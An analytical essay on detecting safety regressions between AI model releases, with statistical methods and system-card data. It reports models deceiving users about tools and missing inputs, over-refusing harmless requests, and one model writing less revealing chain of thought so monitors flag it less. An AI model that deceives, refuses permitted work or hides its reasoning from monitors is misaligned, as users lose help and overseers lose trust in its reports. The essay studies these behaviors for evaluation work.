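The safety score for nonviolent illicit behavior rose by almost 9 points, while the score for sexual content fell by 6. OpenAI counts the lower scores for sexual content and self-harm as regressions. It notes that the declines for graphic violence and violent illicit behavior have low statistical significance, although the graphic violence score fell by 7.1 points, more than any other in this release. That score also fell by 3.7 points in the previous release. The combined drop of nearly 11 points is worth testing separately, even if neither decline is convincing by itself.

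OpenAI's HealthBench scores a model's responses in 5,000 realistic health conversations against criteria specific to each conversation. GPT-5.3 Instant scored 54.1%, down from 55.4% for GPT-5.2 Instant. It improved by about 4 points each at asking for missing information and at hedging when a question had no certain answer. But its score for handling emergencies fell by 10.1 points, mainly because of how it judged when to ask for more context before referring someone to care.

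A model that asks more questions might ask them when the user should already be on the way to a hospital. The card doesn't establish that the improvement caused the decline, but the two seem more closely related than a reader would guess from the overall score.

### How the summaries compare with the scores

OpenAI published its safety scores for GPT-5.1, but many readers see only the summary. There, OpenAI described safety as comparable to that of the previous models and named declines in harassment, hateful language and sexual content. The decline in sexual content covers two quite different results, since GPT-5.1 Thinking's score fell by 1.1 points on sexual content in general and by 5.2 points on sexual content involving minors.

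The summary for GPT-5.2 is less complete. OpenAI wrote that both forms generally performed "on par with or better than" their predecessors, but didn't mention in the text that Instant's score had fallen by 6.6 points on harassment and 9.5 on hate. OpenAI also wrote that both forms had especially improved on emotional reliance, although Instant's score there had fallen by 0.7 points.

OpenAI's internal testing found that GPT-5.2 Instant refused fewer requests for sexualized writing, and the company added safeguards in ChatGPT to limit this. The problem appears in the text but not in the table, where the model's score for sexual content rose by a point. The difficult conversations in the standard test apparently didn't include enough of the ordinary requests on which the model had become more permissive.

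OpenAI wrote that GPT-5.3 Instant was on average safer than GPT-5.1 Instant and less safe than GPT-5.2 Instant. A simple average of the eight categories in its main table instead puts GPT-5.3 last, at 90.5%, compared with 90.9% for GPT-5.1 and 91.6% for GPT-5.2. Adding three tests with simulated users, on mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, changes the averages to 92.1% for GPT-5.3, 89.9% for GPT-5.1 and 92.7% for GPT-5.2, which matches OpenAI's order. OpenAI may have weighted the categories differently, but this ranking is a poor basis for a decision because it depends on which tests are included.

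### Difficult tests and real conversations

Some of OpenAI's live measurements differ from its offline evaluations. GPT-5.1 Thinking did slightly worse than its predecessor on the offline test of emotional reliance, but OpenAI found an improvement among real users, with high statistical confidence. GPT-5.3 Instant's offline self-harm scores fell, but live testing showed no increase in bad responses.

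The offline and live results can both be correct because they measure different things. The offline tests on these subjects are close to a worst case, since they typically use very long conversations in which an earlier model has already behaved badly, and the new model has to break that pattern. Live measurements show how often something goes wrong in practice, but bad responses are so rare that a small A/B test gives only a rough estimate. Live results are also available only once people are using the model, which is one reason OpenAI now tries to forecast them by having a new model answer past conversations.

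The widest gap was in tests of deception, which OpenAI defines as misrepresenting the model's reasoning or actions in a response. GPT-5.2 Thinking deceived users much less often than GPT-5.1 Thinking in real conversations, but much more often in some artificial situations.

| Situation | GPT-5.1 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 7.7% | 1.6% |
| Prompts like those that had led to deception before | 11.8% | 5.4% |
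| Question about a missing image, strict answer format | 34.3% | 88.8% |
| Question about a missing image, flexible format | 34.1% | 54.0% |
| Browsing tool that returns only errors | 9.4% | 9.1% |
| Impossible coding tasks | 17.6% | 25.6% |

In the missing-image test, OpenAI removed the charts from questions about charts and checked whether the model answered anyway. OpenAI attributes part of the increase in such answers to instructions such as "Only output an integer", which leave no room to explain that the image is missing. The model had become stricter about following instructions, which conflicted with honesty in this test. But the rate also rose by 20 points when the format was flexible, so strict format instructions explain only part of the increase.

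OpenAI considers some of the coding failures arguably harmless because the model tried to build a missing codebase from scratch and didn't falsely claim success.

The missing-image problem would probably never show up in an overall rate from real conversations. If one conversation in a thousand involved a missing image, a rise of 54.5 points in those cases would add only about 0.05 points to the overall rate, far less than the 6.1 points by which it fell.

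### Scores that change after publication

Scores from successive cards don't give a reliable trend, because the same model's scores change from one card to the next. OpenAI warns that it tests the latest version of each older model and that results vary between runs.

GPT-5.1 Thinking scored 100% on protecting personal data in its own system card but 93.1% in the next one, where GPT-5.2 Thinking scored 96.6%. The second card shows an improvement of 3.5 points, but comparing each model's score from its own card shows a decline of 3.4. The three percentages would match a test of 29 conversations in which the model handled 29, 27 and 28 safely. If the test is that small, changing a single response could erase either difference.

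Larger changes come from the tests themselves. GPT-5.1 Instant scored 85.3% on nonviolent illicit behavior in its card and 65.6% in the card for GPT-5.3 Instant. GPT-5.2 Instant's HealthBench score likewise went from 47.6% to 55.4%. The newer card has no separate row for harassment, so it doesn't show whether GPT-5.3 Instant recovered what GPT-5.2 Instant had lost. Scores are reasonably safe to compare only within one card.

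### The GPT-6 models

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026 as its most capable model at the time, shows that a model can become safer without getting worse at something else. It had a bad outcome in 3.4% of workplace tasks designed to induce mistakes such as unauthorized payments, down from 18.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Its health scores rose or held steady. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Astra's hallucination rate on a knowledge test fell from 92% to 51%, while its accuracy rose by 4 points.

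However, Astra became harder to monitor. Developers look for misconduct by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before an answer. OpenAI found that Astra includes less incriminating information there and has more control over what it writes. In chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed instructions about how to reason 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. When told to think about anything except the question, it described sunlight on a wooden desk and still gave the right answer.

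This makes the improvement in alignment harder to interpret, because OpenAI judged misbehavior in simulated coding work from the chain of thought. A model that reveals less there would get fewer flags even if it behaved no better. The workplace tests are less affected because they measure outcomes, such as whether a payment went through.

The smaller models show a more familiar side effect, in which a change of style reduces quality. GPT-6 Sol's answers on HealthBench were about 45% shorter than those of GPT-5.6 Sol. The score fell from 55.6 to 47.1, or from 57.0 to 53.2 after OpenAI adjusted for length. The length-adjusted score rose slightly on HealthBench Consensus, which uses a stricter set of criteria. The shorter answers seem to have left out useful details without making the most important advice worse.

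All three GPT-6 models scored slightly lower than the GPT-5.6 models on cybersecurity safety in ordinary chats, but were much better at resisting prompts designed to get around their safeguards. On chat requests from real use, the safety score was 98.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 97.0% for GPT-6 Astra and 95.7% for GPT-6 Sol, while Luna's fell from 98.6% to 95.1%. The share of cybersecurity attacks that failed rose from 59.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 91.5% for GPT-6 Astra. A developer who tested only with such attacks would have missed the small decline on ordinary chats.

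### Gemini and Claude

Google reports changes between versions but usually not the underlying scores. The table lists the changes, in percentage points, reported in Google's *Gemini 2.5 Flash Model Card* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite* (2026) and *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026). For violations and unjustified refusals, a plus sign means the model got worse.

| New model | Violations, text | Violations, images | Violations, several languages | Better tone | Unjustified refusals |
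|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +8.7 | +12.9 | +1.6 | +12.7 | not reported |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | −8.1 | 0 | −0.9 | +3.0 | +5.3 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | −1.4 | 0 | −5.5 | −3.3 | +0.3 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash is the clearest case of safety getting worse as helpfulness improves. Google trained it to follow instructions better and to answer requests that earlier models wrongly refused. Its score for following instructions while remaining safe rose by 33.5 points over Gemini 2.0 Flash.

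In the April preview, instruction following had gained 30.1 points and text violations had risen by 4.1. Both increases were larger in the final version. Accuracy on SimpleQA, a test of factual questions, fell from 29.9% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 26.9% for the final version.

Google reviewed the flagged responses by hand and concluded nearly all were false alarms or not egregious. The real violations were mostly sexually suggestive or hateful content that users had explicitly requested, often for creative work such as historical fiction. A separate team ran its own evaluations and found about the same level of safety as before.

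These checks make serious harm less likely, but false alarms would explain a rise only if the automated grader made more of them on the new model's responses than on the older model's. That could happen if the new model wrote more fiction on sensitive subjects. Google doesn't report how often the grader was wrong about each model.

Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite changed in the opposite direction, with text violations falling by 8.1 points and unjustified refusals rising by 5.3. Google DeepMind attributes the extra refusals to the model's greater caution on sensitive topics. Its predecessor avoided this trade-off. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Model Card* reports that violations on requests with images fell by 21.7 points and unjustified refusals by 14.4.

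Other releases brought milder changes. Google's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* reports that text violations fell by 3.1 points and unjustified refusals stayed low. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* reports that text violations rose by only 0.1 points. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* reports that overall safety was similar to the previous version's but slightly worse in languages other than English.

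Gemini 3.6 Flash became safer but less pleasant in tone. Claude Sonnet 5 became less sycophantic, with a similar change in tone. This is roughly the reverse of what happened to GPT-4o. Anthropic's system cards are more useful for diagnosis than most because they trace some declines to a particular subject.

Many of the declines at OpenAI and Google involve hateful and sexual content, including those in GPT-5.1 Thinking, GPT-5.2 Instant and GPT-5.3 Instant, and most of the genuine ones in Gemini 2.5 Flash. The limits in these areas depend heavily on context, since the same sentence may be acceptable in a novel and abusive in a message to a stranger. Developers also loosen these limits on purpose when users complain about refusals. But OpenAI's scores for hate have risen as sharply as they have fallen, so developers have reason to check these areas but can't assume which way the scores will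 move.

### Safety and over-refusal across models

If more caution always made models less helpful, safer models would refuse more harmless requests. OpenAI's tests of six recent models on biology questions provide a small check of this. The first two columns of figures come from OpenAI. The other two are estimates of how well each model separates dangerous requests from harmless ones and how readily it refuses.

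| Model | Severe-risk requests handled safely | Harmless requests not refused | Separation $d$ | Threshold $t$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 95.8% | 91.7% | 3.1 | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.3% | 98.9% | 3.9 | 2.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 94.6% | 98.9% | 3.9 | 2.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.8% | 97.8% | 4.9 | 2.0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 99.8% | 96.4% | 4.7 | 1.8 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 98.5% | 95.8% | 3.9 | 1.7 |

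The correlation between the two percentages is −0.12 across all six models, which suggests almost no trade-off, but −0.77 without GPT-5.5 Thinking, which suggests a strong one. A correlation that depends this much on one model isn't informative.

The estimates in the last two columns come from a simple model of detection. Suppose that a language model gives every request a danger score. Harmless requests average 0 and dangerous ones average $d$, both with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of 1, and the model refuses anything above a threshold $t$. Then

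$$\text{harmless requests answered}=\Phi(t),\qquad \text{dangerous requests refused}=\Phi(d-t),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$. Lowering $t$ makes the model safer and less helpful. Raising $d$ allows it to improve on both.

By this estimate, GPT-6 Luna refuses more readily than GPT-5.6 Luna but is no better at telling the two kinds of request apart. It refused 4.2% of harmless requests, up from 1.1%. OpenAI notes that some of Luna's higher robustness scores may reflect a broader tendency to refuse. Astra and GPT-6 Sol also became more cautious, but they got better at recognizing dangerous requests as well.

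The estimate is rough because a model can also respond safely without refusing, and because a few responses can change $d$ a lot when scores are near 100%. If we replace the severe requests with ones that could serve good or bad purposes, Astra's separation rises only from 3.6 to 3.9, and Luna's falls from 3.7 to 3.5.

OpenAI reports that all three GPT-6 models handled both harmful and legitimate requests better overall than GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5. On biology, however, all three refused more harmless requests than their GPT-5.6 counterparts. An overall improvement can therefore coexist with a trade-off in one subject, and a biologist would notice the trade-off more than the improvement.

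Users' experience also depends on safeguards outside the model. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* system card, new cybersecurity safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol blocked about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those for earlier models. OpenAI acknowledged that the safeguards could interfere with legitimate use, and it let people retry a blocked request on a less capable model. Testing the model alone would not detect this kind of over-refusal.

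### Why these records don't identify causes

Between two releases, a company may change the training data, the rewards, the safety policies and sometimes the underlying model, and OpenAI hasn't published a version of GPT-5.3 Instant with only one of those changes. The model gives fewer caveats and scores lower on sexual content, but the data don't show whether the lower score is a side effect of the new style, a deliberate change in policy or the result of a flaw in an unrelated batch of examples.

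Two comparisons narrow the possible causes, though neither isolates a particular training change. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite is based on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, so a completely new design probably doesn't explain its extra refusals. The two forms of GPT-5.2 had opposite results, so whatever lowered Instant's score on hate either didn't apply to Thinking or affected it differently.

OpenAI's choice of test conversations adds a bias, because a new model will usually do better on earlier models' failures even if it is no safer overall. Suppose two models each fail on 5% of conversations, but on different ones. On a test built from the first model's failures, the first model would score 0% and the second 100%, because the test would include none of the second model's failures.

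OpenAI's conversations are less one-sided than this, since older models still pass most of them. But the bias makes new versions look better than they are, so the regressions in the cards are more believable than the improvements. The bias probably also keeps some regressions out of the cards, especially on requests that the previous version handled well.

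## How to tell a regression from noise and forecast it before release

A safety score can fall because the new model is worse or because it happened to give a few more bad responses. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) had 40 combinations of model and settings answer the same 180 questions twice. Nothing had changed between the two rounds, but the scores typically differed by about 3 percentage points. Many changes reported in published system cards are no larger than that.

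### How many prompts a test needs

Suppose the old version handles a share $p_1$ of prompts safely and the new version a share $p_2$. A test at the 5% level raises a false alarm 5% of the time when nothing has changed. Its power is the chance that it detects a real change of a given size, and researchers usually aim for 80%. If each version answers its own random sample, the number of prompts per version is

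$$n=(1.96+0.84)^2\;\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}.$$

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. For a fall from 95% to 93%, the fraction is $0.1126/0.0004\approx 281$. Multiplying by 7.85 gives about 2,200 prompts.

| Change to detect | Prompts per version |
|---|---|
| Safe responses fall from 95% to 90% | 430 |
| Safe responses fall from 95% to 93% | 2,200 |
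| Safe responses fall from 95% to 94% | 8,200 |
| A rare failure rises from 0.05% to 0.10% | 47,000 |
| A rare failure rises from 0.05% to 0.07% | 235,000 |

Halving the difference takes roughly four times as many prompts. Rare failures need so many because most prompts produce no failure in either version.

Small tests miss many regressions. Kaplan's test of harmful requests had 35 questions and could reliably detect only changes of at least 11 to 23 percentage points. After fine-tuning on correct medical advice, a Qwen model refused 79% of these requests, down from 87%. This 8-point drop may be the ordinary damage from harmless fine-tuning, but the test was too small to tell.

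The formula also assumes that the prompts are unrelated. Six paraphrases of one question provide less information than six different questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) examined a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Accounting for the shared passages roughly tripled the standard error (the typical size of the chance error in a score), so the test was only about as precise as one with 1,000 unrelated questions. Safety tests that translate each prompt into several languages have the same problem. The remedy is to treat each group of related prompts as one unit.

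### Comparing both versions on the same prompts

A developer can save prompts by giving both versions the same ones. Suppose 1,000 prompts produce these results:

| | New version safe | New version unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Old version safe | 915 | 35 |
| Old version unsafe | 15 | 35 |

The old version scores 95% and the new one 93%. If the developer treats the scores as coming from separate samples, the p-value is 0.06, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference this large 6% of the time. But both versions were tested on the same 1,000 prompts, and the 950 on which they agree don't help determine which is safer. The new version does worse on 35 of the other 50 and better on 15. If each version were equally likely to be the worse one on each of those 50 prompts, a split at least this uneven would occur only 0.7% of the time. This calculation is McNemar's exact test, which *Confidence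 Is Not a Promise* (2026) uses whenever it compares two methods on the same items.

With this rate of disagreement, about 970 prompts give 80% power, instead of 2,200 for each version. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that pairing usually cuts the variance of the difference to about that of a single model's score, which halves the number of prompts needed. Pairing reduces the number less for rare failures if they are mostly due to chance, because the two versions then seldom fail on the same prompt.

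Much of the remaining noise comes from the random choice of words, so averaging several responses to each prompt helps too. On a programming test with 164 questions, Wang estimates that two models must differ by 11 points for a significant result without pairing, 8 points with pairing, and 2 to 4 points with pairing and averaging. Averaging can't remove the noise from the choice of prompts. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to get steadier answers, since this changes the model's behavior and can make the score depend more on which questions the test includes.

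### Testing many properties at once

A developer who looks for side effects has to test many properties, and each test adds a chance of a false alarm. With 20 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one is

$$1-0.95^{20}\approx 0.64.$$

The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the significance level by the number of tests. Each test then uses a level of 0.25%, and the chance of any false alarm stays below 5%. But the test with 2,200 prompts per version would detect a fall from 95% to 93% only 41% of the time, down from 80%. Restoring the 80% detection rate would take about 4,200 prompts per version for every property.

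The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It sorts the 20 p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no larger than its rank times 0.25%, and flags that result and all those before it. This limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged results, rather than the chance of getting even one.

Correction matters most when someone draws conclusions from a long list of comparisons. *evalci* (2026) reanalyzed a public comparison of models and found that a third of the gaps between neighbors in the ranking were not significant after correction. In safety screening, though, a false alarm leads only to another test, while a missed regression reaches users. So it can make sense to screen at the 5% level and retest any flagged property on fresh prompts. An unchanged property would fail both tests at most 0.25% of the time, the same limit as with Bonferroni's correction.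 A property that really fell from 95% to 93% would fail both tests 64% of the time, compared with 41% detection under Bonferroni's correction, and only the flagged properties would need more prompts.

Retesting also gives a fairer estimate of the size of a regression. Kaplan first measured seven dimensions of a model trained on harmful medical advice. The largest change included a fall of about 18 points in how often the model declined power or resources it didn't need. On newly written questions, the fall was 12 points. Some shrinkage is normal when researchers select the largest changes, because chance usually contributed to their size. Combining all seven dimensions into one score would have avoided multiple tests, but the combined score didn't change.

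### Why "no significant difference" doesn't show that a model is safe

Suppose a developer tests each version on only 200 separate prompts and again finds 95% and 93%. The 95% confidence interval for the change runs from −6.7 to +2.7 points. The difference isn't significant, but the data are compatible with a fall of more than 6 points. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) explains that a non-significant result can mean either that two methods are equivalent or that the test was too small. If a developer treats such a result as evidence of no regression, a smaller test makes a real regression more likely to go unnoticed.

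A non-inferiority test avoids this. Before seeing the results, the developer chooses a margin, the largest acceptable fall. The new version passes only if the confidence interval excludes falls of that size or larger. With a margin of 2 points, three invented results come out as follows.

| Prompts per version | Observed change | 95% interval | Usual test | Non-inferiority test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
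| 200 | −2.0 | −6.7 to +2.7 | no significant difference | not passed |
| 2,000 | 0 | −1.4 to +1.4 | no significant difference | passed |
| 20,000 | −0.5 | −0.9 to −0.1 | significant fall | passed |

The last result is a real regression, but it is smaller than the threshold the developer had agreed to treat as a concern. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports a similar case, in which running models a different way produced a statistically significant change in their safety scores that was smaller than the paper's 2-point margin.

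If both versions are truly 95% safe, testing each on about 1,900 prompts gives the new version an 80% chance of passing. If the new version is truly 1 point worse, the same chance requires about 8,200 prompts per version. Running both versions on the same prompts and comparing the paired results reduces both numbers.

The margin has to suit the starting rate. A fall from 98% to 96% doubles the failures, while a fall from 70% to 68% raises them by only about 7%. For rare failures, a limit on the ratio makes more sense, such as no more than 1.2 times the old rate. Developers should also keep comparing against one fixed older version, since otherwise each release could lose almost the full margin and still pass, and the losses would add up.

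Declaring a margin is not standard practice. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) examined 16 sources claiming that a compressed model was as good as the original, and none had set a margin beforehand. The section on harmful requests with images in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) states that minor regressions are not statistically significant. It gives no margin, so readers can't tell how large a regression OpenAI would have accepted.

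A model that fails on none of 1,000 test prompts could still have a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%. In September 2026, OpenAI added a note to its GPT-6 Astra card saying that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

Even a test result with a clear margin applies only to the conditions tested. Kaplan trained Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice with varying shares of harmful answers, then tested each version with step-by-step reasoning on and off. The table shows the change, in points, in how often the model declined unneeded power or resources, compared with a version trained only on correct advice.

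| Harmful share of the training data | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 |

At a share of 75%, the interval with reasoning on runs from −3.2 to +1.4 points, so the model would pass a test with a 5-point margin. The same weights do 30 points worse with reasoning off, which is how many operators run models to save money.

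### When the grader changes

Most safety scores come from another language model, so a change in that grader can look like a change in the model being tested. For example, *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that upgrading a grader shifted essay scores by up to 13% of the scale.

A newer grader can be more lenient than the version it replaces. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had old and new versions of three models score the same research proposals. The new Qwen was more lenient by about 0.3 standard deviations. The new Gemma was stricter on examples chosen to check it, but not clearly so on the rest. The new Mistral gave the same score to 93% of the proposals, although it wrote specific comments about each one.

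These changes need different remedies. If a new grader is merely more lenient, a developer can convert the old scores to the new scale. If it ranks responses in a different order, no conversion works and the developer has to rescore the old responses. A grader that gives nearly everything the same score is useless for that test. Zhang and Yang could distinguish the three problems with about 200 trial gradings. They studied proposals, and the Mistral grader still worked on computer code, so developers of safety tests would have to check their graders on their own material.

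A grader can also change without notice while a developer is monitoring a product. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) addresses this with anchors, a fixed set of examples that people have labeled. The current grader rescores an anchor at regular intervals. Changes in the product can't affect the anchors, so if the gap between the grader's scores and the human labels shifts, the grader must have changed.

Checking this gap repeatedly creates another multiple-testing problem. When Li repeated an ordinary test at the 5% level after every new score, it raised a false alarm in 75% of the runs in which nothing had changed. Li's alternative works like a series of bets. It starts with one unit of imaginary money and stakes some of it on each new score showing a shift. While the grader stays the same, the bets gain nothing on average, so the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 5%, however often the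 developer checks.

When Li replaced a Gemini 3.1 Pro grader with Gemini 3.5 Flash, the method correctly identified the grader as the cause in all 60 runs. A stricter grading prompt was a harder case because it also made the product appear to get worse, and the method was right in 110 of 120 runs.

Comparing two versions before release is simpler, because the developer can keep the old version's responses and grade both sets with the same grader. Kaplan points out that a constant bias in the grader then cancels out. But the bias may not be constant if the new version writes differently. *PromptOps* (2026) uses "judge drift" to mean a decline in a fixed grader's agreement with people as the cases it grades change.

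Suppose both versions truly break a rule in 1% of responses and the grader catches 90% of those violations. If it wrongly flags 0.5% of the old version's acceptable responses and 1% of the new version's, the measured violation rates are 1.4% and 1.9%. The apparent rise of more than a third comes entirely from the grader's errors. To rule this out, people have to label a sample of responses from both versions.

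### Simulating a release

In June 2026, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, described how OpenAI tries to forecast the rate of misbehavior in ordinary use, which tests on difficult prompts can't show. Deployment simulation has five steps:

1. Draw a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, and cut each one off after a user's message.
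2. Have the new model write the next response.
3. Search the responses automatically for kinds of misbehavior that nobody was tracking.
4. Fix a grading prompt for each kind of misbehavior and use the share of bad responses as the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same grading prompts to real conversations and compare the results with the forecast.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, all from users who allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. It tracked 20 kinds of misbehavior, including hateful content, encouraging emotional reliance and lying about the use of tools. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team registered predictions on March 6, 2026, before the model's release. It then improved the method and registered new predictions on April 20, after the release. Nobody on the team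 looked at the outcomes until April 21, so the final forecasts were still blind.

Real conversations also look less like tests. When asked to tell the two apart, GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of simulated ones, and nearly all of the traditional tests as evaluations.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues compared the simulations with OpenAI's usual tests on difficult prompts. Across the three releases, the real rate of a type of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulations predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of them, and the difficult prompts did so in 7. Only four of the 13 cases belong to the blind forecast for GPT-5.4. The simulations got all four right, and the difficult prompts got two right.

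This evidence is promising but limited. The methods disagreed in only five of the 13 cases, and the simulations were right in all five (McNemar's test, p = 0.06). Three of the five involved extremism, where the difficult prompts had produced no violations in any version and so couldn't predict a change. On the 14 smaller changes, the simulations were right 8 times and the difficult prompts 9 times, and a developer can't know before release which changes will be large.

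The forecasts of actual rates were typically closer than might be expected from the direction results. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the research, reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all releases. The table shows some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 responses.

| Behavior | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
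|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Reinforcing delusions or mania | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple, but it did not predict the increase in emotional reliance, which rose by a factor of 2.5. Its worst error was on calculator hacking, in which a model uses a web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted a steep fall in this behavior, but it tripled, reaching 21 times the forecast.

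Overall, the GPT-5.4 forecasts were no better than assuming that every rate would stay the same. Williams and colleagues scored each forecast $p$ by how surprising the outcome was:

$$-\frac{1}{N}\Big(K\log p+(N-K)\log(1-p)\Big),$$

where $K$ is the number of bad responses among $N$. Lower is better. The simulation had the better score for 11 of the 20 behaviors, but its average was slightly worse, with a p-value of 0.66 for the hypothesis that it would be better. Common behaviors dominate this average. The success on lying about tools almost exactly offset the failure on fabricated facts, and calculator hacking tipped the balance.

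The team corrected two errors after seeing the outcomes, although both corrections made its method look worse. One correction strengthened the baseline that used difficult prompts, which raised the p-value for the method's advantage over it from 0.006 to 0.047. Because the team made this correction after seeing the outcomes, the comparison is no longer a clean test of a registered prediction.

To find the source of the errors, the researchers also simulated GPT-5.4 on its own conversations. The largest errors came from differences between the simulation and the real product, such as how tools behaved. Without those differences, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5, which suggests that better engineering could help considerably. OpenAI has since worked on coding tasks, using another model to imitate the tools. When a model had to tell real task records from simulated ones,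 it picked the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to chance.

OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behavior that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. The search for new kinds of misbehavior is less sensitive. The team calculated that a search of about 700,000 conversations should find any new kind that occurs in at least 3 of 100,000 responses, assuming that it never misses something that appears ten times. The search found no new kinds in GPT-5.4. A retrospective search would have caught calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, where it first appeared.

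### The forecast for GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI used the method for GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026. It had both GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 write new responses to past GPT-5.5 conversations, then compared the two simulations. Errors that affect both simulations equally cancel out. OpenAI forecast that the overall rate of disallowed content would stay about the same, with two significant changes. Disallowed sexual content would rise by 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07% of responses, and poor mental health responses would fall by roughly 40%, from 0.03% to 0.02%.

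OpenAI tested each category at the 10% level without correcting for multiple comparisons. Ten independent tests at that level produce one false alarm on average, so one of the two changes could easily be noise. The choice is still reasonable for screening because a correction would require many more responses. Detecting the rise in sexual content with 80% power takes about 185,000 responses per model at the 10% level, and would take about 350,000 with Bonferroni's correction for ten tests.

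The method's record is a better reason for doubt. A 40% rise is a factor of 1.4, and the earlier forecasts were reliable only for changes of at least a factor of 1.5. For sexual content, the simulations had predicted the wrong direction in all three earlier releases. OpenAI had changed the method since then, and simulated rates for GPT-5.5 differed from its real ones by a median factor of only 1.2. But because of those changes, OpenAI couldn't fairly check the forecasts it had published for GPT-5.5.

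OpenAI concluded that the rate of sexual content was still low and didn't materially change the model's risk. That conclusion is about the size of the harm, not whether the rise is real. If the forecast is right, the change amounts to 200 more violations per million responses. OpenAI could have checked the increase directly by running the simulation again on fresh conversations.

OpenAI has continued to simulate internal coding tasks. According to Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many serious misalignment flags as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 such tasks.

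### What outsiders can do with public conversations

Researchers outside OpenAI can't see private ChatGPT conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) had five OpenAI models write new responses to about 100,000 of these conversations and compared the results with real rates of misbehavior.

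The old WildChat conversations worked better than one might expect, with an average error of a factor of 2.44 in Williams and colleagues' comparison, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. Testing on WildChat also revealed calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to the real one. But individual forecasts could be wrong by a factor of ten, and the WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would do better on a given behavior only 64% of the time.

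With 100,000 responses per model, an outsider has an 80% chance of detecting a behavior's rise from 0.05% to about 0.08% of responses. That calculation covers only chance variation, and the larger uncertainty is whether a change seen on old WildChat conversations also occurs in current use. Errors were about 37 times as large for six behaviors linked to tools and longer tasks, which WildChat's short conversations rarely involve.

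Outsiders usually can't read a model's private reasoning. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error in forecasts of misaligned behavior only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but it made forecasts of how often a model concealed its uncertainty about three times less accurate.

The same conversations can be used to compare models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 of the prompts to 15 models from four companies and used GPT-5.4 Thinking to check for any misaligned behavior. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic auditing tool that uses invented scenarios, and the two rankings agreed on 53 of the 55 pairs of models. The grader may favor models from its own company. Replacing it with o3 hardly changed the order, but o3 is also an OpenAI model, so a grader from another company would be a better check.

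## How to design an evaluation suite that catches regressions

None of OpenAI's release tests for the sycophantic GPT-4o update measured sycophancy, so larger samples would not have caught the problem. A suite's precision matters only if it tests the behavior that gets worse. One way to choose the tests is to take known failures and work out which test would have caught each of them.

### Every property, after every change

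A developer should measure every property after every training change, including properties with no obvious link to it. The bias benchmark BBQ, for instance, pairs unanswerable questions with versions that the accompanying text does answer. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 was right on 98.6% of the unanswerable questions, up from 97.5% for Sonnet 4.6, but on only 72.4% of the answerable ones, down from 88.1%. The drop came almost entirely from the model choosing "cannot be determined" when the text identified the right person. A developer who used only the unanswerable questions would have recorded a small gain in fairness and missed that the model had become overcautious.

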